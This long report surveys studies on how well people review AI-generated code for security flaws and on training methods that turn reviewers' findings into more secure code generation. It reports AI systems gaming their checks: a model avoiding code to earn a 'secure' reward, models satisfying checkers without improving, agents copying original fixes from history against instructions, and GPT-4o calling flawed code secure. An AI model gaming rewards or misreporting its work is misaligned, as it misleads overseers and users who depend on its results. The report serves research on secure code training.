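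People may distrust AI as an author and still accept its output when checking takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions on a labelling task unrelated to code. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they viewed AI favourably.

Giving human reviewers an AI-written review doesn't clearly help them find serious flaws. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers given such reviews found more minor problems, but didn't find more of the serious ones or save time.

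None of these experiments measures how many security flaws people find in code written by a current agent. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a similar planned study, which will compare how well people repair vulnerabilities with and without a model's help. Hidden tests will check whether the repairs are secure. The study was still in the pilot stage as of June.

### Why similar totals can hide disagreement

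Researchers also use human judgement as the standard for measuring static analysers. In the study by Firouzi and Ghafari, people passed 61% of the 1,080 samples and Semgrep passed 60%, but the two agreed on only 65% of individual samples.

The study also reports that Semgrep caught 54% of the vulnerable samples and that 52% of its alerts were right. Those rates imply roughly these counts:

| | Vulnerable, according to people | Secure, according to people |
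|---|---|---|
| Semgrep raised an alert | 227 | 210 |
| Semgrep raised no alert | 194 | 449 |

Semgrep missed about 194 vulnerable samples and raised about 210 false alarms. Because these errors nearly cancelled out, its total count of vulnerable samples was close to correct, even though it misclassified about 400 samples. If a developer had trained a model only on the samples Semgrep passed, about 30% of the training examples would have been vulnerable.

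CodeQL made a different mix of mistakes. It caught only 34% of the vulnerable samples, but 67% of its alerts were right.

Firouzi and Ghafari report that Semgrep agreed with people on 65% of samples and CodeQL on 61%. But their counts above imply about 63% for Semgrep, and the same calculation gives about 68% for CodeQL, so it is unclear which tool agreed with people more often. Both sets of figures imply that CodeQL missed about two-thirds or more of the vulnerable samples.

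The study can't show how accurate its reviewers were, because it treats their final judgement as correct. One reviewer examined every sample and a second checked 108 of them, with a faculty expert to settle disagreements. The two reviewers agreed almost perfectly, but people with similar knowledge can make the same mistake.

They also had an easier job than ordinary reviewers, because each sample came from a task designed to test one weakness type and they looked only for that type. A sample they rated secure could still contain a different flaw, familiar or not.

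In one example, GPT-4o wrote a program that was supposed to redirect visitors only to pages on example.com, but an address such as `https://example.com@evil.com` could get past its check. A browser treats the part before the @ sign as a username and goes to evil.com. The analysers raised no alert, and GPT-4o repeatedly presented the code as secure. When the researchers gave the model a hint such as "open redirect risks", it found the remaining problems and fixed them. The researchers helped here by naming a known type of flaw, which a reviewer can't do for a new class.

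### How much generated code do people review?

Even a good reviewer can only find flaws in code that reaches them, and the best-known surveys measure how many developers use AI, not how much of its output they check. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) cites a figure from GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot, that more than 92% of developers use AI coding tools. Firouzi and Ghafari report that Stack Overflow's 2025 survey found 82% had used OpenAI's GPT models for work in the past year.

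Public GitHub records provide some evidence about review. A coding agent there usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) collected 11,048 completed pull requests by agents in fairly popular projects. Maintainers had merged 61% of them, and 1,249 (11%) had no comment from a person. Someone may have carefully read the pull requests that had no comments, and some comments on the others may not have been about security.

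Review records also vary widely between agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found them for 51.2% of Copilot's pull requests but only 5.4% of those by OpenAI's Codex. The gap may be partly due to incomplete data, so these figures aren't reliable estimates of how much code people reviewed. Copilot's pull requests averaged 3.6 human reviews each. Half of Claude Code's pull requests waited more than 12.6 hours for a first human review.

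These figures cover public projects, where maintainers often check changes from strangers. They leave out private company code and people who build an application alone with an agent, who may have no reviewer. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study by Sabouri and colleagues in which developers eventually kept only 52% of code suggestions, but developers can reject code for many reasons besides security.

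In Khojah and colleagues' study, reviewers spent about 40 seconds looking at the 25-line section when it had the AI label. At that rate, looking at 10,000 lines would take roughly four and a half hours, not counting time to run the program, follow connections between files or write comments. Simpler code would take less time, but a flaw that depends on several files could take much more.

Reviewers seem to take more care when a change is obviously about security. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that agents' security-related pull requests took longer to review than their other pull requests and were merged less often. But Rabbi and Turzo (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, identified only 675 security-related pull requests among more than 33,000, or about 2%.

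A change to a search page or a registration form can also introduce a vulnerability, and a reviewer may read it without thinking about security. Under those conditions in the 2022 experiment, only one reviewer in 33 noticed that the program was writing passwords to its log.

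## How is a reviewer's finding turned into training?

Developers usually train a model on a reviewer's finding by pairing the flawed code with a fixed version and adjusting the model's weights to make the fixed version more likely. They can also turn the finding into a test and reward the model for passing it. Both approaches have made known types of flaw less common in small open models. Researchers disagree about how much this training reduces a model's ability to write working code, and the results depend heavily on who or what decides that code is secure.

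### From a review comment to a training example

Suppose a model wrote the first version of this function for the shop's search page, and a reviewer replaced it with the second:

```
Flawed:
def find_orders(db, user, text):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + user + "' AND item = '" + text + "'"
    return db.execute(query)

Fixed:
def find_orders(db, user, text):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ? AND item = ?"
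    return db.execute(query, (user, text))
```

The reviewer records the flaw as CWE-89, SQL injection. Someone then adds an instruction, such as "Write a function that finds a customer's orders by item name." The instruction doesn't mention security because most users won't, and the model has to learn to use placeholders without being told. The instruction and the two functions make one training example.

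A training program uses the example to calculate a loss, a number that is high when the model is unlikely to write the right code. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One example has little effect, so developers collect hundreds or thousands. After training, they test the model on different tasks, for example by asking it for a dentist's booking system and checking whether it uses placeholders. They also need to check that it can still solve ordinary programming problems.

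Few published experiments start with a person reading a model's output. For *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024), He, Vero and colleagues searched GitHub for fixes that programmers had already made. They filtered 145 million changes by keyword and size, which left about 150,000. CodeQL could analyse about 25,000 of these, and it confirmed 1,211 as fixes by finding a certain type of flaw before the change and none after. Cleaning and rebalancing left 465 before-and-after pairs. The team added 803 hand-checked pairs from an earlier project, for a total of 1,268 in 25 weakness types. GPT-4 wrote the instructions for the new pairs.

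### Training on the fixed code alone

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on the instruction and the corrected function. The model learns to predict each token of the corrected function, and training doesn't use the flawed version.

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Insecure Coding Habits Die Hard*, tried this with 37,540 flawed C programs. They repaired the programs using hand-written rules, kept the 33,975 that were fully repaired according to CodeQL, and trained four open models on them. To save computing power, they left the original weights unchanged and trained only added weights, which made up fewer than 1% of the total.

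A StarCoder2 model with 7 billion parameters, trained with the better of two methods, produced a program that compiled and raised no CodeQL alert for 43 of 68 test prompts, up from 19. Part of the gain came from more programs compiling, but the share of compiled programs with no alert also rose, from 54% to 80%. For the 3-billion-parameter version, the total rose from 20 to 36, but the share among compiled programs rose only from 63% to about 70%. The largest model, CodeGen-16B, went from 22 to 25 at best. The team didn't test whether any of the programs did what the prompt asked.

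One problem with this method is that the fixed function is mostly the same as the flawed one. To measure how much this matters, Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, fine-tuned one copy of a model on the secure halves of the 803 hand-checked pairs and another on the vulnerable halves, then compared how the weights had moved. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, about 96% of the changed weights had moved in the same direction in both copies. The secure and insecure code had changed the model in nearly the same way, presumably because both copies were mostly learning the style of the examples.

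### Changing only the tokens that matter

SafeCoder, the method that He, Vero and colleagues designed, avoids this by concentrating on the tokens that differ between the two versions. It uses one loss for each:

```
L_sec = − Σ  m · log P(token of fixed code   | instruction, earlier tokens)
L_vul = − Σ  m · log(1 − P(token of flawed code | instruction, earlier tokens))
```

Each sum runs over all the tokens in that version. The mask, m, is 1 for a token that differs between the versions and 0 for one that they share, so the shared tokens add nothing. Lowering the first loss makes the secure tokens more likely, and lowering the second makes the insecure ones less likely.

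The two versions of `find_orders` are identical up to `customer = `, where the fixed one continues with a question mark and the flawed one with a quotation mark. If the model gives the question mark a probability of 20% and the quotation mark 75%, the question mark adds −ln 0.20, or 1.61, to the losses and the quotation mark adds −ln(1 − 0.75), or 1.39. If training changes the probabilities to 90% and 5%, these amounts fall to 0.11 and 0.05.

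SafeCoder mixes these examples with ordinary instructions and answers, which use the usual loss, so the model keeps learning to be useful in the same training run.

He, Vero and colleagues trained six open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and had each write 100 programs for each of 60 tasks. CodeQL classified 59% to 70% of the programs as secure when the models had ordinary instruction training, and 89% to 93% when they were trained with SafeCoder. Scores on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, fell by one to three percentage points.

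The masks and the penalty for insecure tokens both helped. For StarCoder-1B, 92.1% of generated code was secure with the full method, 87.0% without the penalty and 79.9% without the masks.

These models are now old, but the method is still a common point of comparison. The scores are probably too high, because CodeQL both confirmed the new training pairs and graded the results. The team also tested whether code worked on a separate set of problems, so the scores don't show how many of the secure programs worked. The 60 tasks covered weakness types in the training data, and results on other types, which come later in this report, were much weaker.

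### Learning from comparisons

*PROSEC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2025) builds training data from the model's own mistakes. For each weakness type, another language model writes tasks that are likely to provoke it. The model in training attempts them, and a static analyser, used in place of a reviewer, picks out the flawed answers. The model then gets the analyser's finding and tries to fix its code. If the fix passes the analyser, the flawed and fixed versions become a training pair.

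ProSec then uses preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another:

```
loss = − log σ( β · A(fixed) − β · A(flawed) − γ )
```

A is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to an answer. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, β sets the weight of the difference between the answers, and γ is the margin by which the fixed answer should score higher.

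Suppose β is 10, γ is 5, and A is −0.5 for the fixed `find_orders` and −0.4 for the flawed one. The expression in brackets is then −6 and the loss is about 6. If training moves the averages to −0.3 and −1.0, the expression becomes 2 and the loss falls to 0.13. The loss depends only on the gap between the averages, so −1.3 and −2.0 would give the same loss, even though the model would then be less likely to write either function. The formula alone therefore doesn't prevent training from making working code less likely.

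Xu and colleagues therefore added pairs that teach the opposite preference for ordinary tasks. Text shown on a web page needs cleaning, for example, but text that a program prints to its user's own screen may not. In these pairs, the normal code is preferred over the code with the extra security step. When the team kept only a tenth of the pairs, the vulnerable share of one model's code fell to about 6%, but the model solved only 15% of ordinary programming problems, compared with 43% before training.

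With the full method, the share of CodeLlama-7B's code that was vulnerable fell from 52% to 26% on 694 tasks from CyberSecEval. For Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, it fell from 51% to 33%. Both models became slightly better at ordinary programming problems. As with SafeCoder, static analysis supplied the training labels and graded the security results.

### Did the training damage working code?

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, tested both methods again and found much larger losses. They also tested their own method, SecCoderX, which uses reinforcement learning. These are their results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The last two columns come from CWEval, a benchmark that runs the code to check both security and function:

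| | Ordinary problems solved | Secure answers | Function tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before security training | 79.9% | 33.6% | 60.2% |
| SafeCoder | 62.1% | 19.5% | 41.3% |
| ProSec | 59.5% | 27.4% | 48.6% |
| SecCoderX | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.1% |

By this measure, SafeCoder and ProSec made the model worse at both security and programming. Both methods still seemed to improve security on CyberSecEval, which checks code without running it. This suggests that some of the original gains came from code that passed a security check but didn't work.

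Wu and colleagues were promoting their own method, and their comparison may understate how well SafeCoder works. He, Vero and colleagues wrote that SafeCoder did not cover models that had already been through instruction training, and Wu and colleagues used such models in their comparison. Wang, Das and colleagues, who describe starting from pretrained models, got a better result with SafeCoder. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it raised the share of answers that were both secure and working from 60% to 75%, but lowered the share that worked from 81% to 78%.

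SafeCoder doesn't always cause large losses, but a developer can't assume it will be harmless on a new model. Any test of security training should check both properties on the same piece of code.

### Subtracting a bad habit

Wang, Das and colleagues also introduced a method called SecVecCoder in July 2026. They train one copy of a model to prefer the fixed version of a function and another copy to prefer the flawed version, using the same 803 pairs for both. The loss is much like ProSec's and compares only the tokens that differ. The changes in the two copies' weights mostly point in opposite directions, unlike those from ordinary fine-tuning.

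They then combine the copies with simple arithmetic on the weights:

```
new model = original + (secure copy − original) − 1.5 × (insecure copy − original)
```

Each bracket is a task vector, which records how much training changed each weight. The formula adds the secure copy's changes and subtracts one and a half times the insecure copy's changes. For the shop's function, this moves the model towards using placeholders and away from pasting in text.

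The team tested six open models on 17 tasks from the same nine weakness types as the training pairs. The share of answers that both worked and passed CodeQL's check rose by 2 to 36 percentage points. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 60% to 96%, and its answers also worked more often. But DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B went only from 66% to 68%, while SafeCoder brought it to 79%.

These results are promising, and it helps that the team measured both properties together. However, the test has only 17 tasks, so a single task is worth almost six points. The team also seems to have chosen the factor of 1.5 because it did best on those same 17 tasks, which makes the scores look better than they would on new ones.

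### Rewarding secure attempts

In reinforcement learning, the reviewer's finding can shape the reward instead of becoming a pair. The reward is the score given to each of the model's attempts at `find_orders`, and most of the difficulty is in designing it.

In *SecureCodeRL* (2026), code earns reward for passing tests and loses some if Bandit reports a serious problem. *PurpCode* (2025) first used a cruder rule, with a reward of 1 if the answer passed every check and 0 if it failed any. The model learned to avoid writing code, because an answer without code always counted as secure. The developers then gave the full reward only to answers that contained secure code. A refusal without code earned 0.8, since a model should refuse malicious requests and refusing is better than writing vulnerable code.

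Wu and colleagues train a separate model to act as the judge. It reads the new code, looks for a particular weakness type, and decides whether the flaw is there. Their full reward is:

```
reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)
```

The format score is 1 if the answer is laid out correctly. The security score is 2 if the judge finds no flaw and 0 otherwise. The length score is 1 if the code is about as long as what the model wrote before training, −0.5 or −2 if it is much shorter, and −2 if it is more than 50% longer. The similarity score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the new code's structure matches the old code's.

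If the fixed `find_orders` has a similarity of 0.9 to the model's original answer, its total score is 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.9 = 7.8. The flawed version scores only 2 because its security terms are zero. An almost empty function would count as secure, but its length score of −2 brings its total down to about −3.

This formula doesn't check whether the code works. Wu and colleagues considered it too expensive to write tests for all 24,000 training tasks, so they used length and structure as a substitute. This worked reasonably well, since SecCoderX is the only method in their table that improved security without a large loss elsewhere, though the security gain was only five points. Across four sets of test cases, the judge caught 81% of the vulnerable code on average, but only 59% of the code it flagged was vulnerable.

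### Attacks as the reward

A reward can also come from running the code and attacking it. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FALCON that does this. One model writes short attack scripts, and FALCON runs them against the new code in an isolated environment and records what happens. For the shop, a script might call `find_orders` with Ana's name and the text `lamp' OR 'a'='a`. Then 21 fixed detectors check the record for signs of a successful attack. FALCON discards invalid scripts, such as ones that perform the dangerous operation themselves instead of making the shop's code do it.

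The reward is the average of two scores. The first is the share of ordinary tests that the code passes. The second is 0 if a detector finds a successful attack and 1 otherwise. If both versions of `find_orders` pass all the ordinary tests, the fixed one earns a reward of 1 and the flawed one earns 0.5.

Le and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with different security rewards, then measured how often the code was both secure and working according to tests that played no part in the training:

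| Source of the security reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Trained judge | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Analyser and judge | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| Attacks | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| Attacks and analyser | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| Attacks and judge | 52.0% | 77.3% |

All the models steadily improved on the reward they were trained with. But when the smaller model trained with the analyser or the judge alone, its real performance eventually fell while its reward kept rising. It was apparently learning to satisfy the checker without writing better code. Combining the analyser and the judge didn't solve this, but adding attacks to either one helped a lot.

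This is the strongest published evidence that the source of the judgement matters, although it comes from the designers of the winning system. In a separate test by Le and colleagues, CodeQL caught only 34% of the vulnerable code, the same share as in Firouzi and Ghafari's manual review. A reward based on such a tool will often reinforce insecure code.

Attacks have limits too. FALCON's detectors are based on catalogue entries and cover 33 CWE numbers. Le and colleagues also reused attack scripts they had prepared before training, and warn that a model could learn to resist those scripts.

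### Feedback without retraining

Developers can also give a finding back to the model and ask it to fix the code. When Le and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4-mini, up to five rounds of feedback from attacks raised the share of secure, working answers on CWEval from 61% to 87%. When the feedback was another model's opinion of the code, the share of answers that model judged secure rose by 16 percentage points, but the share that were actually secure and working didn't improve.

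Xu and colleagues found that a model without ProSec training produced code about as secure as a ProSec-trained model's when it got up to five chances to fix the code after an analyser's report. With ten chances, its code was more secure. However, these repairs make every request take longer and cost more.

A repair like this helps with one program and is then forgotten. Firouzi and Ghafari propose storing reviewers' feedback outside the model, so that it can look up advice on similar tasks. Their design works like this:

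1. Before the model writes code, the system searches the store for relevant advice and adds it to the request.
2. Static analysers and language models check the code and write a report.
3. Human experts review the report. If they disagree with it, the system saves their explanation as new advice.
4. The advice stays unused until a second reviewer approves it, which protects against mistakes and deliberate sabotage.

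Each piece of advice has a trust weight between 0 and 1:

```
trust = min(1, starting confidence + a × number of approvals + b × success rate)
```

The success rate rises when experts accept code written with the advice and falls when they don't. When the system searches the store, it ranks items by trust weight, similarity to the request, and source, with human feedback ahead of general security information.

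If an analyser had missed the flaw in `find_orders`, the reviewer's explanation would go into the store. When someone later asked for the dentist's booking system, the system might retrieve that explanation as a reminder to use placeholders. If the analyser had caught the flaw, it would have agreed with the reviewer and nothing would be saved. The store would therefore fill up with the cases that tools get wrong, which is a sensible use of experts' time.

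A team can use this approach with a model whose weights it can't change, and can delete bad advice immediately. But the approach depends on recognising that two tasks are similar, and a model doesn't always follow the advice it gets. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, naming the exact weakness type in the request barely helped.

Firouzi and Ghafari describe the design as conceptual and did not test it. Their comparison of analysers with human reviewers supports collecting expert feedback, but it doesn't show that storing and retrieving that feedback makes later code more secure.

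### How many labels, and how good are they?

The methods use very different amounts of data. SecVecCoder used 803 pairs, SafeCoder used 1,268, and Chae and colleagues used almost 34,000 programs. Adding more data seems to help less than improving its quality or variety. In one comparison by Xu and colleagues, a model's code was vulnerable 33.1% of the time after training on SafeCoder's data and 28.9% after training on an equal amount of ProSec's. Training on all of ProSec's data, about seven times as much, lowered the rate only to 25.0%.

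He, Vero and colleagues found that rare combinations of weakness type and programming language needed extra weight, so they duplicated examples until each combination had at least 20. Going beyond 20 made little difference for the code models.

A bigger concern is that the "secure" examples may not be secure. *We Fact-Checked Our Own Security Dataset. Here's What We Fixed* reports an audit of SecureCode, a public training set. Of 1,412 examples about web security, 25 had serious faults. In seven, the "secure" version still contained the vulnerability. Four fixed a different problem from the one they described, and the other 14 had the wrong label. Among 750 examples about AI systems, three had to be removed. One was supposed to find and remove passwords and other secrets by measuring how random a piece of text was, but the measurement was always zero, so it never removed anything.

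The audit found seven bad fixes in 1,412. That rate of 0.5% is reassuringly low, but it excludes any faults the audit missed. The maker had published the dataset and trained models on it before anyone noticed these seven. It has since retrained the whole family of models on the corrected data, but the post doesn't report whether their code became more secure.

Tests can also wrongly reject secure code. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared tests that programmers had written for past vulnerabilities with tests that a model wrote for the same vulnerabilities. Both kinds caught more than 98% of the vulnerable solutions, but the programmers' tests rejected 16.7% of the secure solutions, compared with 2.8% for the model's tests.

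Most of the human errors came from tests that checked for a detail of the original fix. For example, a test for `find_orders` might require a question mark in the query and so reject a solution that builds the query safely with a library. The model had instructions to test whether the attack worked, wherever the defence was. When the two kinds of test disagreed, the team settled the matter by attacking the code. When they agreed, the team assumed they were right, so code with a flaw that both missed would count as secure.

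Wang, Zhao and colleagues then used the tests to choose training examples. They had a stronger model attempt 679 tasks based on past fixes, kept the attempts that passed both the functional and the security tests, and fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on them. On SusVibes, the share of its solutions that worked rose from 12.9% to 28.0%, and the share that were both working and secure rose from 2.1% to 5.9%. Most of the improvement came from writing more code that works. Among working solutions, the secure share rose only from about 17% (4 of 24) to 21% (11 of 52).

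They also found that coding agents often cheat on such tasks. In 16% of 5,174 runs on SusVibes, the agent used the original solution despite instructions not to, usually after finding it in the project's saved history. Training on those runs would reward the model for copying a human's fix. The team removed the history and other copies of the solution from its own training tasks.

These teams trained only open models, which anyone can retrain. Their experiments show little about what companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do with findings from their own reviewers or customers. Haynes's suggestion that Anthropic had begun training Claude for security was a guess based on a higher benchmark score.

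### When the fixed version is still flawed

If the reviewer had used a placeholder for `text` but left `user` pasted into the query, anyone who could choose their own username could still attack the "fixed" function, and both versions in the training pair would contain the same flaw.

None of these teams measured what its method would do with the remaining flaw, but the formulas show roughly what to expect. Fine-tuning on the fixed version alone would make the flaw more likely, along with everything else in the function. SafeCoder's masks would exclude the flaw because its tokens are the same in both versions, so the two security losses would neither punish nor reward it. In ProSec's comparison, the flaw would count on both sides and mostly cancel out. With reinforcement learning, the result would depend on whether any test or attack included a malicious username. If none did, the half-fixed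 function would get the same full reward as a secure one.

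## Does the correction carry over to errors nobody labelled?

Correcting a model's known flaws often reduces other kinds of flaws too, though usually by less, and in some tests not at all. The best recent results come from training models to reason about possible weaknesses before they write code. Every test so far uses types of weakness that specialists already know, so there is no direct evidence about new types. Correction can also add flaws or teach a model to write whatever its reviewers approve.

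### How a review can miss a rare error

Suppose a model makes a certain error once in 10,000 functions, and reviewers read 10,000 functions chosen at random. The chance that none contains the error is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. Yet a million functions from the same model would contain about 100 instances of it.

That calculation assumes that reviewers recognise the error whenever they see it. If they sometimes miss it, the formula becomes:

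```
chance of no report = (1 − p × d)^n
```

Here p is how often the error occurs, d is the chance that a reviewer catches it, and n is the number of functions reviewed. With p at 1 in 10,000 and n at 10,000, the results are:

| Chance of catching the error on sight | Chance that nobody reports it |
|---|---|
| 100% | 37% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 21% | 81% |
| 0% | 100% |

The 21% is the share of reviewers who found the unchecked number in the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues.

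More reviewing helps in every row except the last, where nobody recognises the error. Perfect reviewers would need to read about 30,000 functions to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. At 40 seconds per function, that would take one person about 330 hours.

A clean review also doesn't rule out a rare error. Even if perfect reviewers find nothing in 10,000 functions, the error could still plausibly occur in up to 3 of every 10,000 functions (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or 300 in a million.

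The formula treats the error as equally likely in every function, but real errors cluster. If a model made this error only in functions that read digital certificates, a random sample would include few functions where it could appear. A reviewer who asked the model for fifty such functions might find the error within minutes, but would first need a reason to ask for them.

For errors that nobody reports, any improvement has to come from transfer, meaning that corrections of labelled flaws also reduce unlabelled ones.

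### Tests on weakness types left out of training

To test whether the correction carries over, researchers leave some known weakness types out of the training data, correct the model on the rest, and check whether it also improves on the types they left out. This substitutes for a test on unknown flaws, which nobody can run because the tester has to be able to tell when a flaw is there.

An early test of this kind appears in *Large Language Models for Code* (2023), where He and Vechev introduced a method called SVEN. It trains a short sequence of numbers that goes in front of every prompt, and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. They trained it on nine weakness types and tested it on 17 others, in two groups. He, Vero and colleagues later ran a similar test on SafeCoder, which they had trained on 25 types. Both teams used CodeQL to decide which code was secure:

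| Method and model | Secure code, trained types | Secure code, held-out types |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN, CodeGen-2.7B (4 held-out types) | 59.1% → 92.3% (+33.2) | 53.4% → 77.1% (+23.7) |
| SVEN, CodeGen-2.7B (13 held-out types) | as above | 49.1% → 57.3% (+8.2) |
| SafeCoder, StarCoder-1B | 62.9% → 92.1% (+29.2) | 61.4% → 57.4% (−4.0) |
| SafeCoder, CodeLlama-7B | 66.6% → 91.2% (+24.6) | 49.3% → 50.4% (+1.1) |
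| SafeCoder, Phi-2-2.7B | 69.9% → 90.9% (+21.0) | 63.3% → 62.8% (−0.5) |
| SafeCoder, Mistral-7B | 63.1% → 89.6% (+26.5) | 57.7% → 67.4% (+9.7) |

SVEN's gain on the first group of held-out vulnerability types was about 70% of its gain on trained types, but its gain on the second group was only a quarter of that on trained types. SafeCoder gained an average of 25 points on trained types and less than two on held-out ones. Jingxuan He, Mark Vero and colleagues concluded that SafeCoder doesn't generalise strongly from one type to another.

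SVEN may have succeeded partly because some held-out flaw types closely resemble trained ones. CWE-119, in the first group, covers memory-buffer errors in general and is the parent entry of two trained types. But SVEN also made models less likely to write passwords into the code, a flaw with no close relative among the nine trained types. On one file-permissions task, however, it lowered the share of secure code by about 20 percentage points.

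Another SafeCoder experiment shows how much the range of training examples matters. He, Vero and colleagues trained Phi-2 only on SVEN's examples, which cover nine types of vulnerability in two languages. Across all 60 tasks, 69.2% of its code was secure, about the same as with no security training (69.9%). When they added their own, more varied examples, the share rose to 90.9%.

### Training a model to look for weaknesses

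The strongest evidence of transfer comes from *SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), a study of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The team had a stronger model solve 1,327 programming tasks, with instructions to list the types of security weakness that might apply, draft the code, and then check and revise it. They then trained weaker models to reason the same way without those instructions.

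To test whether training on one kind of weakness carried over to another, the researchers sorted weakness types into two groups: injection flaws and other mishandling of untrusted text, and mostly memory-safety flaws, such as writing past the end of a buffer. They trained QwQ 32B, an open model, on tasks from one group and tested it on the other.

Security improved in both directions, but it's unclear by how much. According to the results table, the model trained on injection flaws gave answers that were both correct and secure on 73.3% of memory tasks, and 51.3% of its correct answers were secure. The first figure can't be higher than the second, so the labels are probably swapped. If so, the share of answers that were both correct and secure rose by 26.0 points. The abstract gives 9.9 points for the same result, and the table as labelled gives 8.9. Training on all the types raised this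 share by 14.0 points across the whole benchmark.

Some information may also have leaked between the groups, because the team chose training tasks by label. The stronger model's reasoning on an injection task could still have mentioned a memory flaw before ruling it out.

Although the team trained only on Python, all four models they tested also wrote more correct and secure code in C, C++, JavaScript and Go, with gains of 4.5 to 14.0 points.

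Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibe*, applied a similar idea to a coding agent based on the 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. They trained it to identify unstated security requirements and write security tests, as well as to write secure code. They then tried two kinds of further training. One rewarded code that passed functional and security tests, and the other taught the model to write as it would if it had a hint about the flaw. These are the results for whichever worked better in each setting:

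| Tasks | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|
| Existing projects, training benchmark | 13.3% → 15.3% | 23% → 26% |
| Existing projects, held-out types | 7.7% → 19.2% | 38% → 50% |
| New web applications, training benchmark | 18.5% → 33.9% | 55% → 67% |
| New web applications, held-out types | 10.7% → 17.9% | 34% → 45% |

The agent improved on held-out error types in both settings. The larger gain on existing projects doesn't mean transfer worked better than direct training, because those two rows come from different benchmarks.

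Part of the gain comes from the agent writing more working code. On the 78 tasks with held-out types in existing projects, it went from 6 secure solutions out of 16 working ones to 15 out of 30. If the secure share had stayed the same, 30 working solutions would have included about 11 secure ones. So about five of the nine extra secure solutions come from writing more working code, and about four from the higher secure share. With the hint method on new web applications, the secure share for held-out types didn't improve.

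"Held-out" here means only that a CWE number was missing from the training data. One of the three held-out types for web applications is unsafe file upload, which Wang, Peng and colleagues describe as similar to path traversal, a type that was in the training data.

### When correcting one type makes others worse

Training a model on some weakness types can make its code more or less secure against other types, depending on the training method. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Your Mistakes*, trained three small models on C and C++ functions covering 110 weakness types, then counted flaws of 40 other types in the code the models wrote. They compared ordinary fine-tuning on secure code with what they call tree-like self-play. At each point in a secure function where a programmer might introduce a flaw, the model writes its own continuation, and training teaches it to prefer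 the secure original.

| Flaws on held-out types | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Tree-like self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 64 | 50 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 30 | 58 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 37 | 56 | 32 |

Ordinary fine-tuning nearly doubled the number of flaws in the larger Qwen model's code. Chen and colleagues think the model memorised particular fixes. But fine-tuning also raised the model's score on ordinary programming problems from 52% to 73%, so it may have written more complete code, with more places where flaws could occur.

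Self-play lowered the number of flaws for all three models, though only by four or five for the Qwen models. Another language model judged which code was flawed, so differences that small could be errors in judging. Chen and colleagues also report that the improvement carried over to other programming languages, but their flaw counts for CodeLlama are the same there as in their C and C++ test, which makes that result hard to interpret.

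Methods that look up advice while a model writes code can also help with unfamiliar types of weakness, without retraining. *RESCUE* (2025) improved five models by an average of 3.9 points on weakness types missing from its collection of known flaws, with gains ranging from 0.9 to 6.7 points. When *SEEK* (2026) has no example of the right type, it uses the CWE catalogue to find related ones. On 23 tasks covering 13 such types, 85.2% of answers were working and secure. This is a sensible way to handle missing examples, but a flaw that isn't in the catalogue has no related types listed there.

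### Has the model learned a principle?

A model retrained on many corrected functions like `find_orders`, the shop's order search, might learn only the surface pattern of putting a question mark wherever a query compares a column with text. It would then get the dentist's booking system right but still put visitors' text into logs and file names unchecked.

A model that learned the principle "never trust input" would treat text from outside the program as possibly hostile wherever the program used it. It should therefore also write fewer cross-site scripting and log injection flaws, even without corrected examples of either. It should leave alone text that the program itself produced, since a model that cleaned everything would be following another pattern, not the principle.

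By this standard, SafeCoder seems to have taught mostly patterns. SecPI's result suggests something broader, because placeholders don't prevent a write past the end of a buffer. Still, many injection and memory flaws begin with an unchecked value from outside the program, so a model could learn to avoid both just by learning to check such values.

Two of SecPI's other experiments suggest that the training carries over largely because it teaches a habit of looking for problems. In one, the team told the stronger model which weakness types each task involved. Training on the resulting reasoning worked much worse, apparently because the stronger model no longer had to work out what could go wrong. In the other, the team kept the same style of reasoning but trained on ordinary tasks with no obvious security risk. The share of correct answers that were secure rose by 25.9 points, almost as much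 as the 30.0-point rise from training on security-related tasks.

SecureVibe's results suggest the same conclusion. When Wang, Peng and colleagues trained the agent only on secure solutions, it wrote more working code for existing projects, but the share of answers that were also secure fell from 13.3% to 9.3%. The same training helped considerably on new web applications, though.

Such a habit could help a lot with flaws that specialists know but these reviewers never labelled. The model's pretraining data may have covered such a flaw, so that the model only needs to consider it. But SecPI's version of the habit is to go through known weakness types, which don't include a new class of flaw.

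A correction that teaches a broad principle could carry over to more kinds of error. A model that had learned in 1997 to keep outside text out of operating-system commands might have done the same with database queries, before anyone had described SQL injection in print. I think this is the most plausible way for correction to carry over to a new class of error, but nobody has tested it.

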